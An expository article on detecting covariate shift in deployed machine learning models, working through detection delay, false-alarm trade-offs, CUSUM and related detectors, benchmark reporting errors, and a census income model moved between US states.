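# Detection delay and performance under covariate shift in monitored machine learning systems

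## Covariate shift, harmful shift and detection delay

Developers build a machine learning model by fitting a function to past cases whose outcomes they know. They test it on cases they held back, then deploy it so that people or other programs act on its predictions for new cases. The test score is a guide to later performance only while the new cases resemble the old ones. Often they stop resembling them, for example because customers change their habits, a hospital replaces a scanner, or a database table breaks. More of the predictions may then be wrong, although the model still returns them in the same format and at the same speed. Operators therefore run a monitor, a program that compares incoming data with a sample of normal data (the reference data) and raises an alarm when the difference grows too large. Nobody has a reason to distrust the predictions until the monitor raises that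 alarm.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts whether a subscriber to a music streaming service will stop renewing. The model's inputs, X, describe the subscriber, including how much they have listened lately. The outcome, Y, is whether the subscriber left. Statisticians also call inputs covariates or features, and outcomes labels. A loss function scores each prediction against its outcome, in the simplest case 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model f is its expected loss on the data it currently receives, R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the error rate.

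### How the data can change

Write P(X, Y) for the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, meaning how often each combination of the two occurs. It splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

Here P(X) gives how common each kind of subscriber is, and P(Y | X) how likely a subscriber of that kind is to leave.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems (2025)* gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the brightness and contrast of the images differ from anything in the training set.

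Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the same input now has a different correct answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models (2026)* gives the example of a language model with training data from before 2023, which may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team Lionel Messi plays for.

Under label shift, the joint distribution is factored as P(Y) · P(X | Y). The frequency of each outcome, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. In flu season, for example, more patients have flu, but flu patients have the usual symptoms. By Bayes' rule, a patient with a fever is then more likely to have flu than in summer, so label shift normally changes P(Y | X) as well. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, note that mutations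 and partly effective vaccines can also change the symptoms, in which case neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds.

Some authors reserve "concept shift" for cases where P(X) stays fixed, while *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts* (Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Here, concept shift means any change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) also changes.

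### When a shift does harm

Covariate shift can raise a model's risk, lower it or leave it alone. Some arithmetic shows why. Let r(x) be the model's expected loss on inputs of type x. As long as the model and P(Y | X) both stay the same, r(x) is fixed, and the overall risk is an average of r(x) weighted by how common each type is:

R = Σ P(x) · r(x)

Covariate shift changes only the weights. (Importance weighting, a way to estimate risk without new labels, relies on this.)

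Suppose the streaming service's model is wrong about 5% of frequent listeners and 20% of occasional ones. With 80% frequent listeners, the error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If their share falls to 50%, the error rate rises to 12.5%. If their share grows to 95%, the error rate drops to 5.75%, even though the model hasn't changed. If their share stays at 80% but half of them switch from phones to smart speakers, and the model is wrong about 5% of them on either device, the error rate stays at 8% despite a large change in the inputs.

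Podkopaev and Ramdas build this into the definition of what deserves an alarm. The operator picks a tolerance, and a shift is harmful only if

risk after the shift > risk before the shift + tolerance

Every other shift is benign, including one that lowers the risk. With a tolerance of three percentage points, the fall to 50% frequent listeners is harmful because the error rate of 12.5% exceeds the 11% limit. A fall to 70% gives an error rate of 9.5% and is benign. The tolerance can also be relative (say, a tenth more errors than before), or the operator can set a fixed floor such as 80% accuracy. Operators have to choose the threshold themselves because it can't be derived from statistics, so two operators with the same model and data can reasonably disagree on whether a shift is harmful.

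So checking whether the inputs have changed is different from checking whether the error has risen. Inputs can change without raising the error, as with the smart speakers. The error can also rise while the inputs stay the same, for example when a competitor cuts its prices and subscribers with the same habits as before begin to leave.

The size of an input shift does not reliably indicate how much damage it does. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring pretrained models for tabular data, explains why this is true under covariate shift. Accuracy depends only on how much of the data moves into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, but an input monitor responds to movement anywhere, so no such monitor can match its alarms perfectly to harm. Data faults follow the same pattern. Leest and colleagues observe that a failure that blanks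 out a whole group of columns might have little effect, while a short lag in refreshing some other column may do serious damage. Engineers still use input statistics as a stand-in for performance, mostly because the outcomes they would rather check have not arrived.

### From change to repair

Suppose that on March 1 a software update at the streaming service changes the format of user identifiers. The program that counts subscribers' listening can no longer match some of them to their activity, so it records zero for them. March 1 is the change point. The first damage occurs on March 3, when the marketing team sends discounts to loyal subscribers because the model now scores them as about to leave. The monitor raises an alarm on March 9. Engineers diagnose the fault on March 11 and repair it on March 12.

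Detection delay is the time from the change point to the first alarm after it, here eight days. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) write it in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* as (τ − t₀)₊, where t₀ is the last moment before the change, τ is the moment of the alarm, and the plus sign means a negative value counts as zero. Researchers usually count the delay in observations, and the conversion to calendar time matters a lot in practice. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that a delay of 60 observations is two months for a system that takes one reading a day and one second for one that takes 60 readings a second.

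Diagnosis should be a separate stage on the timeline because engineers can rarely tell from an alarm alone what caused it. If people had really been listening less, recorded listening would also have fallen, but more of them would be about to leave, and the model might need to be retrained or recalibrated. With the broken identifiers, actual listening and the actual rate of departures are unchanged, and engineers need to fix the table. The two causes can produce the same shift in the recorded inputs, as Leest and colleagues stress, so an engineer who looks only at those inputs cannot tell which repair to make.

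The change point can also come long before the first damage. If the share of frequent listeners falls from 80% by one point a week, the error rate rises by 0.15 points a week and passes the 11% limit only after week 20. An alarm in week 22 then comes 22 weeks after the inputs began to change and two weeks after the shift became harmful. Both figures are valid detection delays, measured from different changes, so a delay is hard to interpret without its starting point.

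Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its true outcome. It depends on the task, not the monitor, and adds to detection delay only when the monitor uses outcomes. If outcomes take ten days to arrive and the monitor then needs five more days of them to detect a change reliably, the detection delay is about fifteen days. A monitor that tracks only inputs avoids the ten-day wait for outcomes.

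Responding to an alarm also takes time. Simonetto and colleagues report that at the bank BGL BNP Paribas, labels typically take 10 days to arrive and the checks before a new model is deployed take 28. A replacement model needs labelled examples from after the change, so their protocol adds the two delays and makes a retrained model available 38 days after detection. Even with an instant alarm, the old model would stay in use for more than five weeks unless the bank had a fallback.

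### Delay against false alarms

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The score might measure how far last week's inputs are from the reference data. It varies from sample to sample even when the underlying distribution hasn't changed. Raising the threshold prevents many of the false alarms this variation causes, but it also delays detection of a real change because the score has further to rise.

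Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data. The observations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. From observation 500 onward, the mean is 0.1, a change too small to see on a plot. A running score stays near zero before the change and drifts upward after it. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 would detect the change much sooner, but the score also crosses 1 at observation 112, which would cause a false alarm.

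*Quickest Change Detection (2012)* notes that declaring a change at the outset reduces the delay to zero but causes a false alarm. Detection delay is therefore meaningful only when reported with a measure of false alarms. The usual approach is to set a limit on false alarms and look for the monitor with the shortest average delay within that limit. The limit can be set on the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. A monitor that meets this limit will still eventually raise a false alarm. Anytime false-alarm control is stricter because it bounds the probability that a false alarm ever occurs.

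Ordinary statistical tests give neither kind of assurance when an operator simply repeats them. If a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is run every day on fresh, independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Over a year, the operator should expect about 18 false alarms. The team has to investigate each one and may retrain the model needlessly, and after enough false alarms it stops reading the alerts.

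Moving the threshold only trades detection delay against false alarms. To shorten the delay without adding false alarms, an operator needs a score that responds more strongly to the change, or observations that arrive faster. Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the monitor tests for. When the frequent listeners switch to smart speakers, an alarm is correct if the monitor tests for a change in inputs and false if it tests for harm.

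### What a monitor can track, and when

Inputs are available at the moment of prediction, or slightly before. The model's predictions, and for many models its confidence in each, are available as soon as the model computes them. Losses can be calculated only once the outcomes are known. Simonetto and colleagues similarly divide drift detectors into data-based, predictive and error-based types. Because inputs often have hundreds of dimensions, many monitors first reduce each input to a single number, such as the model's confidence or the input's likelihood under a statistical model of normal data.

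A monitor can't use either early signal, inputs or outputs, to detect a concept shift that leaves P(X) unchanged, like the competitor's price cut. A fixed model's outputs are a function of its inputs, so if P(X) stays the same, the distribution of outputs does too. Unlike raw inputs, outputs filter out changes that don't affect the predictions, but a model can be confidently wrong. Losses measure the harm directly, and with enough of them a monitor can detect any kind of shift that raises the risk, but it must wait for the labels.

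The wait for outcomes varies by field. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth (2026)* calls this wait a blind period and reports that card issuers learn of most fraud within days, once customers have had time to react, while insurance claims take months to years to settle. Some outcomes never arrive. For example, a bank cannot observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation (2026)* considers a mental-health model that handles 300 cases a day and may wait a year for outcomes. With a year's wait, the model would make about 109,500 predictions before anyone could check the first.

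Infrastructure and finance are near opposite ends of this range. The US Energy Information Administration updates its public grid monitor every hour with electricity demand for the previous hour, and posts forecasts for the day at about ten each morning (EIA, 2022). The European regulation on electricity market data similarly requires actual consumption figures within an hour of the period they cover (EUR-Lex). A demand forecaster can therefore compute the loss on a morning forecast by that afternoon. The label delay for a grid operator is close to zero, which leaves only the time needed to gather evidence and act on it.

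If a credit model predicts whether a borrower will default within twelve months, the lender cannot confirm a correct "no" until the twelve months are over. A shift that begins in January can affect a full year of lending decisions before the first complete set of outcomes exists. In the meantime, the lender can track applicants' characteristics and the model's scores, which are available immediately, but neither is enough to establish whether the model's error has risen.

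## A CUSUM detector on one input score: calculating delay and false alarms

An operator who knows what normal data look like, and which change to look for, can calculate detection delay and false alarms with a few lines of arithmetic. The standard detector for this case is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up weak evidence from many observations. Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that earlier factory control charts used only the latest measurement and could be very slow to reveal a small change.

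### The recursion, step by step

In the streaming service example, each time the model scores a subscriber, the monitor computes x, the number of standard deviations by which that person's recorded listening falls below the average. Suppose that in the reference data x has a normal distribution with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and density p. The operator wants to catch a fault that would move the mean to 0.5 without changing the standard deviation, giving a new density q.

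The log-likelihood ratio measures how much one observation favours q over p. For these two distributions, with natural logarithms, it is

log q(x)/p(x) = 0.5x − 0.125

A score of 1.7 gives a log-likelihood ratio of 0.725, and e^0.725 is about 2, so the score is about twice as likely after the change as before it. A score of −1.1 gives −0.675 and is about half as likely after the change. A score of 0.25, halfway between the two means, is equally likely before and after.

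CUSUM keeps a running total of this evidence and never lets it fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log q(x_t)/p(x_t)), starting from S_0 = 0

The alarm comes when S_t reaches log A, where A is a number the operator picks. With A = 10,000 the threshold is 9.21. Six made-up observations show how the total moves:

| Observation | Score x | Evidence 0.5x − 0.125 | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
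| 2 | −1.1 | −0.675 | 0 (reset from −0.6) |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.275 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.725 | 0.775 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.95 |

The reset is needed because the time of the change is unknown. Normal observations add −0.125 on average, so without the reset the total would be about −125 after 1,000 of them. If the change happened then, it would take about another 1,000 observations to bring the total back to zero. With the reset, S_t equals the evidence for a change, summed from the starting point that makes it strongest.

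### Why the average run length is at least A

A betting argument gives the result. Imagine a gambler who stakes one new dollar before every observation and leaves all earlier winnings on the table. Each observation multiplies everything on the table by q(x)/p(x). While nothing has changed, these bets are fair, because the average of q(x)/p(x) under p is the sum of p(x) · q(x)/p(x), which is the sum of q(x), which is 1. After t observations the gambler has staked t dollars, and the expected amount on the table is also t. That amount follows its own recursion:

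R_t = (1 + R_(t−1)) · q(x_t)/p(x_t), starting from R_0 = 0

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the main alternative to CUSUM, raises an alarm when R_t reaches A. When a false alarm occurs, the table holds at least A dollars. Fair bets make no money on average, so the gambler must have staked an average of at least A dollars by then. The gambler stakes one dollar per observation, so the average run length is at least A.

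CUSUM tracks the logarithm of the largest value among these bets, while Shiryaev–Roberts tracks the sum of their values. No single bet's value can reach A before the sum does, so the same guarantee applies to CUSUM.

### Why the delay is about log A over the KL divergence

After the change, x averages 0.5, so each observation adds 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.125 to the total on average. That figure is the KL divergence of q from p. The total starts near zero and has to climb to log A, which takes about

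delay ≈ log A / KL divergence = 9.21 / 0.125 ≈ 74 observations

For a normal score whose mean shifts by μ standard deviations, the divergence is μ²/2. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives a divergence of 0.005, and a detector built for that shift needs about 1,840 observations to detect it. A shift one-fifth the size takes 25 times as long to detect.

At 1,000 predictions an hour, 74 observations arrive in under four and a half minutes and 1,840 in about an hour and fifty minutes. At 20 predictions a day, the same delays are 3.7 days and 92 days. The guaranteed average of 10,000 observations between false alarms is 500 days at the slower rate but only ten hours at the faster one, and few teams would accept false alarms that often.

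The operator of the fast system can reduce false alarms to one a year with little added delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of A. That rate requires A = 8.76 million and a threshold of about 16. The delay for the larger move rises from 74 observations to 128, which is still under eight minutes. The slow system has no comparable fix, because most of its delay comes from waiting for data.

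Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that log A divided by the KL divergence is also a lower limit on any detector's worst-case delay, in that no detector can beat it by a fixed percentage as A grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, adds that George Moustakides proved the sharper result fifteen years later that CUSUM has exactly the smallest worst-case delay at every average run length, provided the operator sets the threshold to give that run length.

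The formula is a first-order approximation, and the terms it omits matter at common settings. A threshold of log A guarantees a run length of at least A, but the actual run length is often far longer. David Siegmund's standard correction accounts for the reset and for the overshoot when the last observation carries the total past the threshold. It gives a run length of about 143,000 and a delay of about 70 for the detector above. Lowering the threshold from 9.21 to about 6.55 reduces the run length to 10,000 and the delay to about 49. For the move of 0.1, tuning for the same run length of 10,000 reduces the delay from the formula's 1,840 to roughly 600.

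Operators normally find the tuned threshold by simulation. Halme and Koivunen did so for a mean shift of 0.5 and plotted the worst-case delay against the logarithm of the run length. The points lie on a straight line with slope 1/0.125 = 8, as the theory predicts, so each tenfold cut in false alarms adds about 18 observations to the delay. The formula describes the growth in delay well but gives only a rough estimate of the delay itself.

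### Four ways to measure delay

With the threshold at 9.21, the delay varies from run to run with a standard deviation of around 34 observations, nearly half the average. It also depends on the CUSUM total when the change occurs. Statisticians have proposed several ways to summarize delay, which suit different operators.

| Measure | What it calculates | Operator's question |
|---|---|---|
| Lorden's worst case | Average delay after the least favourable change point and the least favourable data before it | How long might we wait if the change comes at the worst possible moment? |
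| Pollak's conditional average | Average delay for the least favourable change point, over ordinary earlier data, given no false alarm so far | The monitor has been quiet. If something breaks, how long will we wait on average? |
| Shiryaev's Bayesian average | Average delay over a probability distribution for the change point, with a cap on the chance of an alarm before it | Given how often such faults occur, what delay should we plan for? |
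| Share detected within a deadline | Probability of an alarm within m observations of the change | Will we find out in time to act? |

For CUSUM, the least favourable earlier data leave the total at zero when the change occurs. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) points out that Lorden's measure fits cases in which the cause of the change responds to the observations. An example would be an attacker who can see the data and waits for a low total. The measure can seem too pessimistic for faults unrelated to the monitor.

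Shiryaev's measure needs an estimate of how often changes happen. The test based on it updates the probability that a change has already occurred and raises an alarm when that probability reaches a threshold such as 95%, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% if the assumed frequency is right. Teams deploying a new model usually lack a usable estimate of this frequency, though years of incident logs may provide one.

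Which detector performs best can depend on how delay is measured. Halme and Koivunen set CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and two versions of Shiryaev's test to the same average run length of 1,000. CUSUM had the smallest maximum delay, which occurred when the change came at the start. For later changes, the other procedures were faster.

Average delay is the wrong summary when a late alarm is worthless. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) makes this objection for changes that end on their own, where an alarm after the end counts as a miss. With the threshold at 9.21, the detector above has an average delay of about 70 observations, but it misses roughly one change in five if the alarm must come within 100. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) instead maximizes the probability of an alarm inside a fixed window, subject to a minimum average run length.

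Halme and Koivunen give market shifts and cascading power-grid failures as examples in which each extra unit of delay may do more harm than the one before. The engineer H. Vincent Poor showed that when the penalty for delay grows exponentially, the best detector is CUSUM with a small positive constant added at every step, which makes it quicker to raise an alarm.

### What an average run length of 10,000 allows

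An average of 10,000 observations between false alarms does not mean 10,000 quiet observations. While nothing has changed, the CUSUM total keeps falling back to zero, and each new climb has about the same small chance of reaching the threshold. The wait therefore behaves like the wait for a six when rolling a die. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007) proved in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* that, for high thresholds, the time to a false alarm approaches an exponential distribution, and they applied the result to change detectors of this kind. The chance of a false alarm within m observations is then

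1 − e^(−m / average run length)

For m = 1,000 and a run length of 10,000, this gives a 9.5% chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 observations, which take the fast system an hour and the slow one 50 days. Half of all first false alarms come before observation 6,930.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves without approximation that, for the Shiryaev–Roberts type of detector with threshold A, the chance of a false alarm within m observations is at most m/A, which is 10% here.

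Neither result follows from the average alone. A useless detector that tosses a coin, raising an alarm at the first observation on heads and at observation 19,999 on tails, also has an average run length of 10,000. Because a limit on the average still allows false alarms to cluster at the start, *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) also limits the chance of a false alarm by each fixed time. Operators given only an average run length should ask for the chance of a false alarm over a period they care about, such as the first month, or for anytime false-alarm control if even one false alarm would be a serious problem.

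### Two errors in reported delays

Benchmarks often average the delay over only the changes that the detector caught, so a detector that catches the easy changes and misses the rest can look fast. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) provide an example in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, where they ran detectors on the errors of several classifiers as the relation between inputs and labels gradually changed in a synthetic data stream. These are their results for one classifier, an adaptive decision tree. ADWIN compares recent errors with older ones over a window of varying length, and DDM watches for a rise in the error rate. The last column is an added calculation that counts each miss as a delay of 2,000 observations.

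| Detector | Mean delay | Changes missed | Observations between false alarms | Mean delay with misses charged at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 358 | 80% | 23,130 | 1,672 |
| ADWIN | 405 | 30% | 4,365 | 884 |
| CUSUM | 841 | 30% | 28,891 | 1,188 |

DDM has the shortest average delay when misses are left out and the longest when each miss counts as a delay of 2,000. The value 2,000 is arbitrary, but leaving misses out gives the same average as assigning each one the average delay of the detected changes. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, also leave missed changes out of their delay measure, to avoid arbitrarily large penalties, and insist that it be read together with the share of changes detected. A benchmark can instead count each miss as a delay equal to the full length of the event, as the delay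 score for water networks does.

The table also shows why delays at unequal false-alarm rates are not comparable. ADWIN's delay is less than half of CUSUM's, but it raises false alarms more than six times as often, so some or all of its speed might come from a more sensitive setting. Changing the setting alone moves the normal-score detector's delay from about 31 observations at an average run length of 1,000 to about 49 at 10,000.

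A fair comparison of delays requires first adjusting every detector to the same false-alarm rate on data without a change. *What Changed?* (2026) calibrates each detector's sensitivity on unchanged streams until there are no false alarms, then measures misses and delay on separate streams. This matches the false-alarm rates only loosely, because two detectors can both raise no false alarms on a short stream and still raise very different numbers over a year. It is still far better than comparing detectors at their default settings.

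### When the changed distribution is unknown

The calculation so far assumed that the operator knew q, but operators of deployed models rarely do, and a wrong guess can make detection much slower. Suppose the detector is designed for a move of 0.5 and the mean actually moves by 0.1. Each observation then adds 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.125 = −0.075 on average, so the total still tends to fall after the change and reaches the threshold only through a chance run of high scores. By Siegmund's correction, that takes about 7,800 observations. The opposite mistake adds less delay. A detector designed for a move of 0.1 gains 0.045 per observation on average when the mean moves by 0.5, and takes about 205 observations instead of 74.

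A mixture covers several possible sizes of move at once. In the betting picture, the gambler splits each dollar equally between a bet on a move of 0.5 and a bet on a move of 0.1. The bets are still fair, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The correct bet has only half the money, so it must double once more, which takes log 2 = 0.69 of extra evidence. This raises the first-order delay from 74 to 79 observations for the large move and from about 1,840 to 1,980 for the small one. Both increases are small compared with the wait of 7,800 observations that the mixture guards against.

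The generalized likelihood ratio method instead estimates the size of the change from the data. At every step, it tries each possible change point, finds the changed distribution that best fits the later observations, and uses the largest resulting likelihood ratio. Lorden proved that, for a broad family of distributions, the method's delay matches the first-order limit without knowing the change in advance. But the best-fitting distribution also fits noise, so the method needs a higher threshold to limit false alarms. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that the method's memory and computing time grow at least in proportion to the length of the stream. Engineers therefore restrict the search to a recent window, whose best length depends on the unknown size of the change.

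Detection needs more evidence when the change is uncertain in many dimensions. Halme and Koivunen report a lower bound in which K unknown parameters add (K/2) · log log A to the evidence needed. At A = 10,000, that term is about 1.1 for one parameter and 111 for a hundred, compared with 9.2 for log A. The bound holds only as A grows large, so these figures are only rough guides, but they help explain why many monitors reduce each input to a single score.

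E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced, also do not require the operator to know p. They keep only the part of the betting argument necessary for the false-alarm guarantee. An e-detector is any non-negative running quantity M whose expected value when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of observations so far, for every stopping rule and every allowed "normal" distribution. If the alarm is raised when M reaches A, the average run length is at least A. For a score x between 0 and 1 whose mean under normal conditions is at most m, the gambler can multiply the stake by 1 + λ(x − m), with λ between 0 and 1/m. Under those conditions, the expected multiplier is at most 1 whatever the shape of the distribution.

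Shin and colleagues applied the method to the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers game from the 2010–11 season onward. They assumed only that the difference stayed between −80 and 80, and looked for a rise in its average from −1 or below to more than 1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. Such weak assumptions usually add some delay, because a bet that is safe against many distributions gains more slowly than one tailored to the true distributions before and after the change.

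### Gradual changes and correlated observations

A gradual change supplies little evidence at the start. Suppose the mean rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 over 1,000 observations. The increments of a CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 are negative on average until the mean passes 0.25, at observation 500. A mixture that includes smaller shifts starts to accumulate evidence earlier. Cerqueira and colleagues inserted abrupt and gradual changes into seven real data sets and found that most of their 14 detectors did worse on the gradual ones. For gradual changes, they measured the time allowed for detection from the end of the transition. If they had measured it from the beginning, some of their successful detections would have counted as misses.

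Their experiment did not test correlated observations, because they shuffled each data set to remove any existing changes, which also destroyed the time order. Correlation can make false alarms much more frequent, because when high scores tend to follow high scores, CUSUM repeatedly counts partly the same evidence. If the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.5 and decays geometrically with distance, the variance of a long sum triples compared with independent scores. The average run length of the detector with threshold 9.21 then falls from about 143,000 observations to several hundred.

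If the operator can model the dependence, they can compare how likely each score is under p and under q, given the previous scores. In practice, this often means monitoring the errors of a short-term forecast of the score instead of the score itself. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the delay formula can still hold if the average evidence per observation converges to a constant in the long run, with that constant replacing the KL divergence. Without such a model, the operator can set the threshold by replaying long stretches of reference data in their original order.

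E-detectors do not require independent observations, but correlation can still violate their assumptions. In the betting example, the mean of the next score must be at most m given everything seen so far. If m is the all-day average, a score that rises above it every evening violates this condition.

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, describe a model that classifies animal photographs. Its reference data include both day and night, so any batch of night-time pictures differs from them, and a test for whether the two distributions are equal would raise an alarm every night. They suggest giving the detector a context variable, such as the time of day, so that it responds only to differences the context doesn't explain. The operator has to choose these variables in advance, and the detector could then miss a fault that always occurs at night,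 because the time of day would explain it.

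## An income model moved between US states: how input shift changes accuracy

Input shifts of similar size can change a model's accuracy in opposite directions. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) trained a model on US census data from California to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The model is wrong about 17.1% of other Californians, 14.9% of people in Washington DC and 27.8% of people in South Dakota, although the average inputs in DC and South Dakota are about equally far from California's.

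### The data and the measurements

The ACSIncome task uses records from the 2018 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports 1,664,500 records with 10 inputs, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The state a person lives in is not an input.

Cao fitted the model once, on 60% of 195,665 Californian records, using LightGBM, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Cao used another 20% of the records to calibrate the monitors and the last 20% to measure the error. Cao set the limit for harm at 20.1%, three percentage points above the Californian error.

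To measure input shift, Cao reduced each record to six numbers. Five are the combinations of inputs that vary most in California. The sixth is the probability that the income model is wrong about that person, as forecast by a logistic regression trained on Californian data. Cao rescaled the numbers so that among Californians each has a spread of 1 and none is correlated with another. The shift score is the distance between a state's average for these six numbers and California's. The last column of the table is the average forecast probability of error, calculated from the bias that Cao reports.

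| Place | Records tested | Input shift | Actual error | Error forecast from inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 39,133 | 0.02 | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| Washington DC | 2,094 | 0.76 | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Oklahoma | 8,959 | 0.49 | 23.0% | 17.5% |
| Montana | 2,732 | 0.75 | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| South Dakota | 2,450 | 0.68 | 27.8% | 18.6% |
| West Virginia | 4,052 | 0.73 | 28.0% | 17.8% |

Sampling noise can't explain the contrast, since the standard error is about 0.8 points for DC and 0.9 for South Dakota. But Cao chose these places partly for their error rates, to test monitors that can get only a few labels, so the table can't be used to estimate how often a move between states harms accuracy.

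In Cao's other census tasks, a model that predicts long commutes had an error at least 3.5 points above its California error in 46 of the 50 other places. For a model that predicts public health insurance, the largest increase was only 4.5 points. As with DC and South Dakota, two places with similar shift scores had very different errors on the commuting task. Alaska and North Dakota had shift scores of 2.25 and 2.26, but the error was 29.0% in Alaska and 43.5% in North Dakota, compared with 30.9% in California.

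### A different mix of easy and hard cases

A distance has no direction, and the direction decides whether the new inputs are easier or harder for the model. Suppose the income model is wrong about 5% of easy cases, such as students with a few hours of work a week, and 30% of hard ones, whose pay is close to $50,000. As with the streaming service's subscribers, the error rate depends on the mix:

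- 80% easy, 20% hard: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%
- 50% easy, 50% hard: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%
- 95% easy, 5% hard: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%

The model and P(Y | X) are the same in all three.

The model's overall error is an average of its error rates on easy and hard cases, so no change of mix can push it above 30%, the higher of the two rates. At these rates, California's 17.1% error would correspond to 49% hard cases. South Dakota's 27.8% would require 91%, so a change of mix alone seems unlikely to explain it.

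Retraining may not help when the new state has a larger share of people whose incomes are hard to predict. If half the people with the same inputs earn more than $50,000, any model that uses only those inputs will be wrong for half of them.

### Inputs the model has rarely seen

Covariate shift can also bring in people unlike almost anyone in the training data. The model has to extrapolate for them, and how it does so depends more on the type of model than on evidence. A decision tree, for example, can split only at values within the range of its training data. If its last split on working hours is at 60 a week, it treats a rancher's 90-hour week the same as a 61-hour week.

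Errors of this kind are harder to anticipate than those caused by a change of mix, because people who are rare in the training data are usually rare in the test data too. But the errors are easier to repair, because a few hundred labelled examples from the new region may teach the model a pattern it could not learn from the original training data.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, showed that a shift in inputs alone can reduce accuracy. They used only data from California, drew 80% of the training data from people aged 25 or under, and reversed the proportions in the test data. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and their analysis attributed none of the loss to a change in P(Y | X). Two factors may have contributed: older workers' incomes vary more, which makes them harder to predict, and the model had to extrapolate because it had seen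 few older workers in training.

### Estimating the new error from old labels

If only the mix has changed, an operator can estimate the new error without any new labels. Let p(x) be the frequency of inputs x before the shift, q(x) the frequency after it, and r(x) the model's expected loss on them. Then

R_new = Σ q(x) · r(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · r(x)

The right-hand side averages the losses over the old data, weighting each by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). With n old labelled cases, the importance-weighted estimate is (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · lossᵢ.

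Among 1,000 old cases with the 80/20 mix, the model is wrong about 40 of the 800 easy cases and 60 of the 200 hard ones. For a new 50/50 mix, each easy case has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each hard case has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated error rate on the new mix is (40 × 0.625 + 60 × 2.5)/1,000 = 17.5%, which is correct.

The derivation assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same, because otherwise r(x) would differ before and after the shift. It also assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs after the shift had some chance of occurring before it. Without overlap, computing the weight would involve dividing by zero.

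In practice p and q are unknown, so engineers usually estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier assigns a record a probability π of being new, the record's weight is π/(1 − π). A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and 0.999 gives 999, so a small error in a probability near 1 can multiply the weight by ten.

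Large weights cause trouble even when they are exactly right. A common measure is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate. In the example above it is 640 out of 1,000. Now suppose hard cases made up 1% of the old data and make up 50% of the new. The ten hard cases in the sample have a weight of 50 each, and the effective sample size drops to about 40. One more mistake among those ten people raises the estimated error by five points.

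For a single normally distributed input whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, the average of w² is e^(δ²), so n_eff is about n · e^(−δ²). The KL divergence, which governs how quickly a CUSUM detector detects the shift, is δ²/2. The table compares the two, using 10,000 old labels and the first-order CUSUM delay at a threshold of log 10,000.

| Shift δ | Approximate detection delay (observations) | Effective sample size out of 10,000 |
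|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 18 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 5 | 183 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

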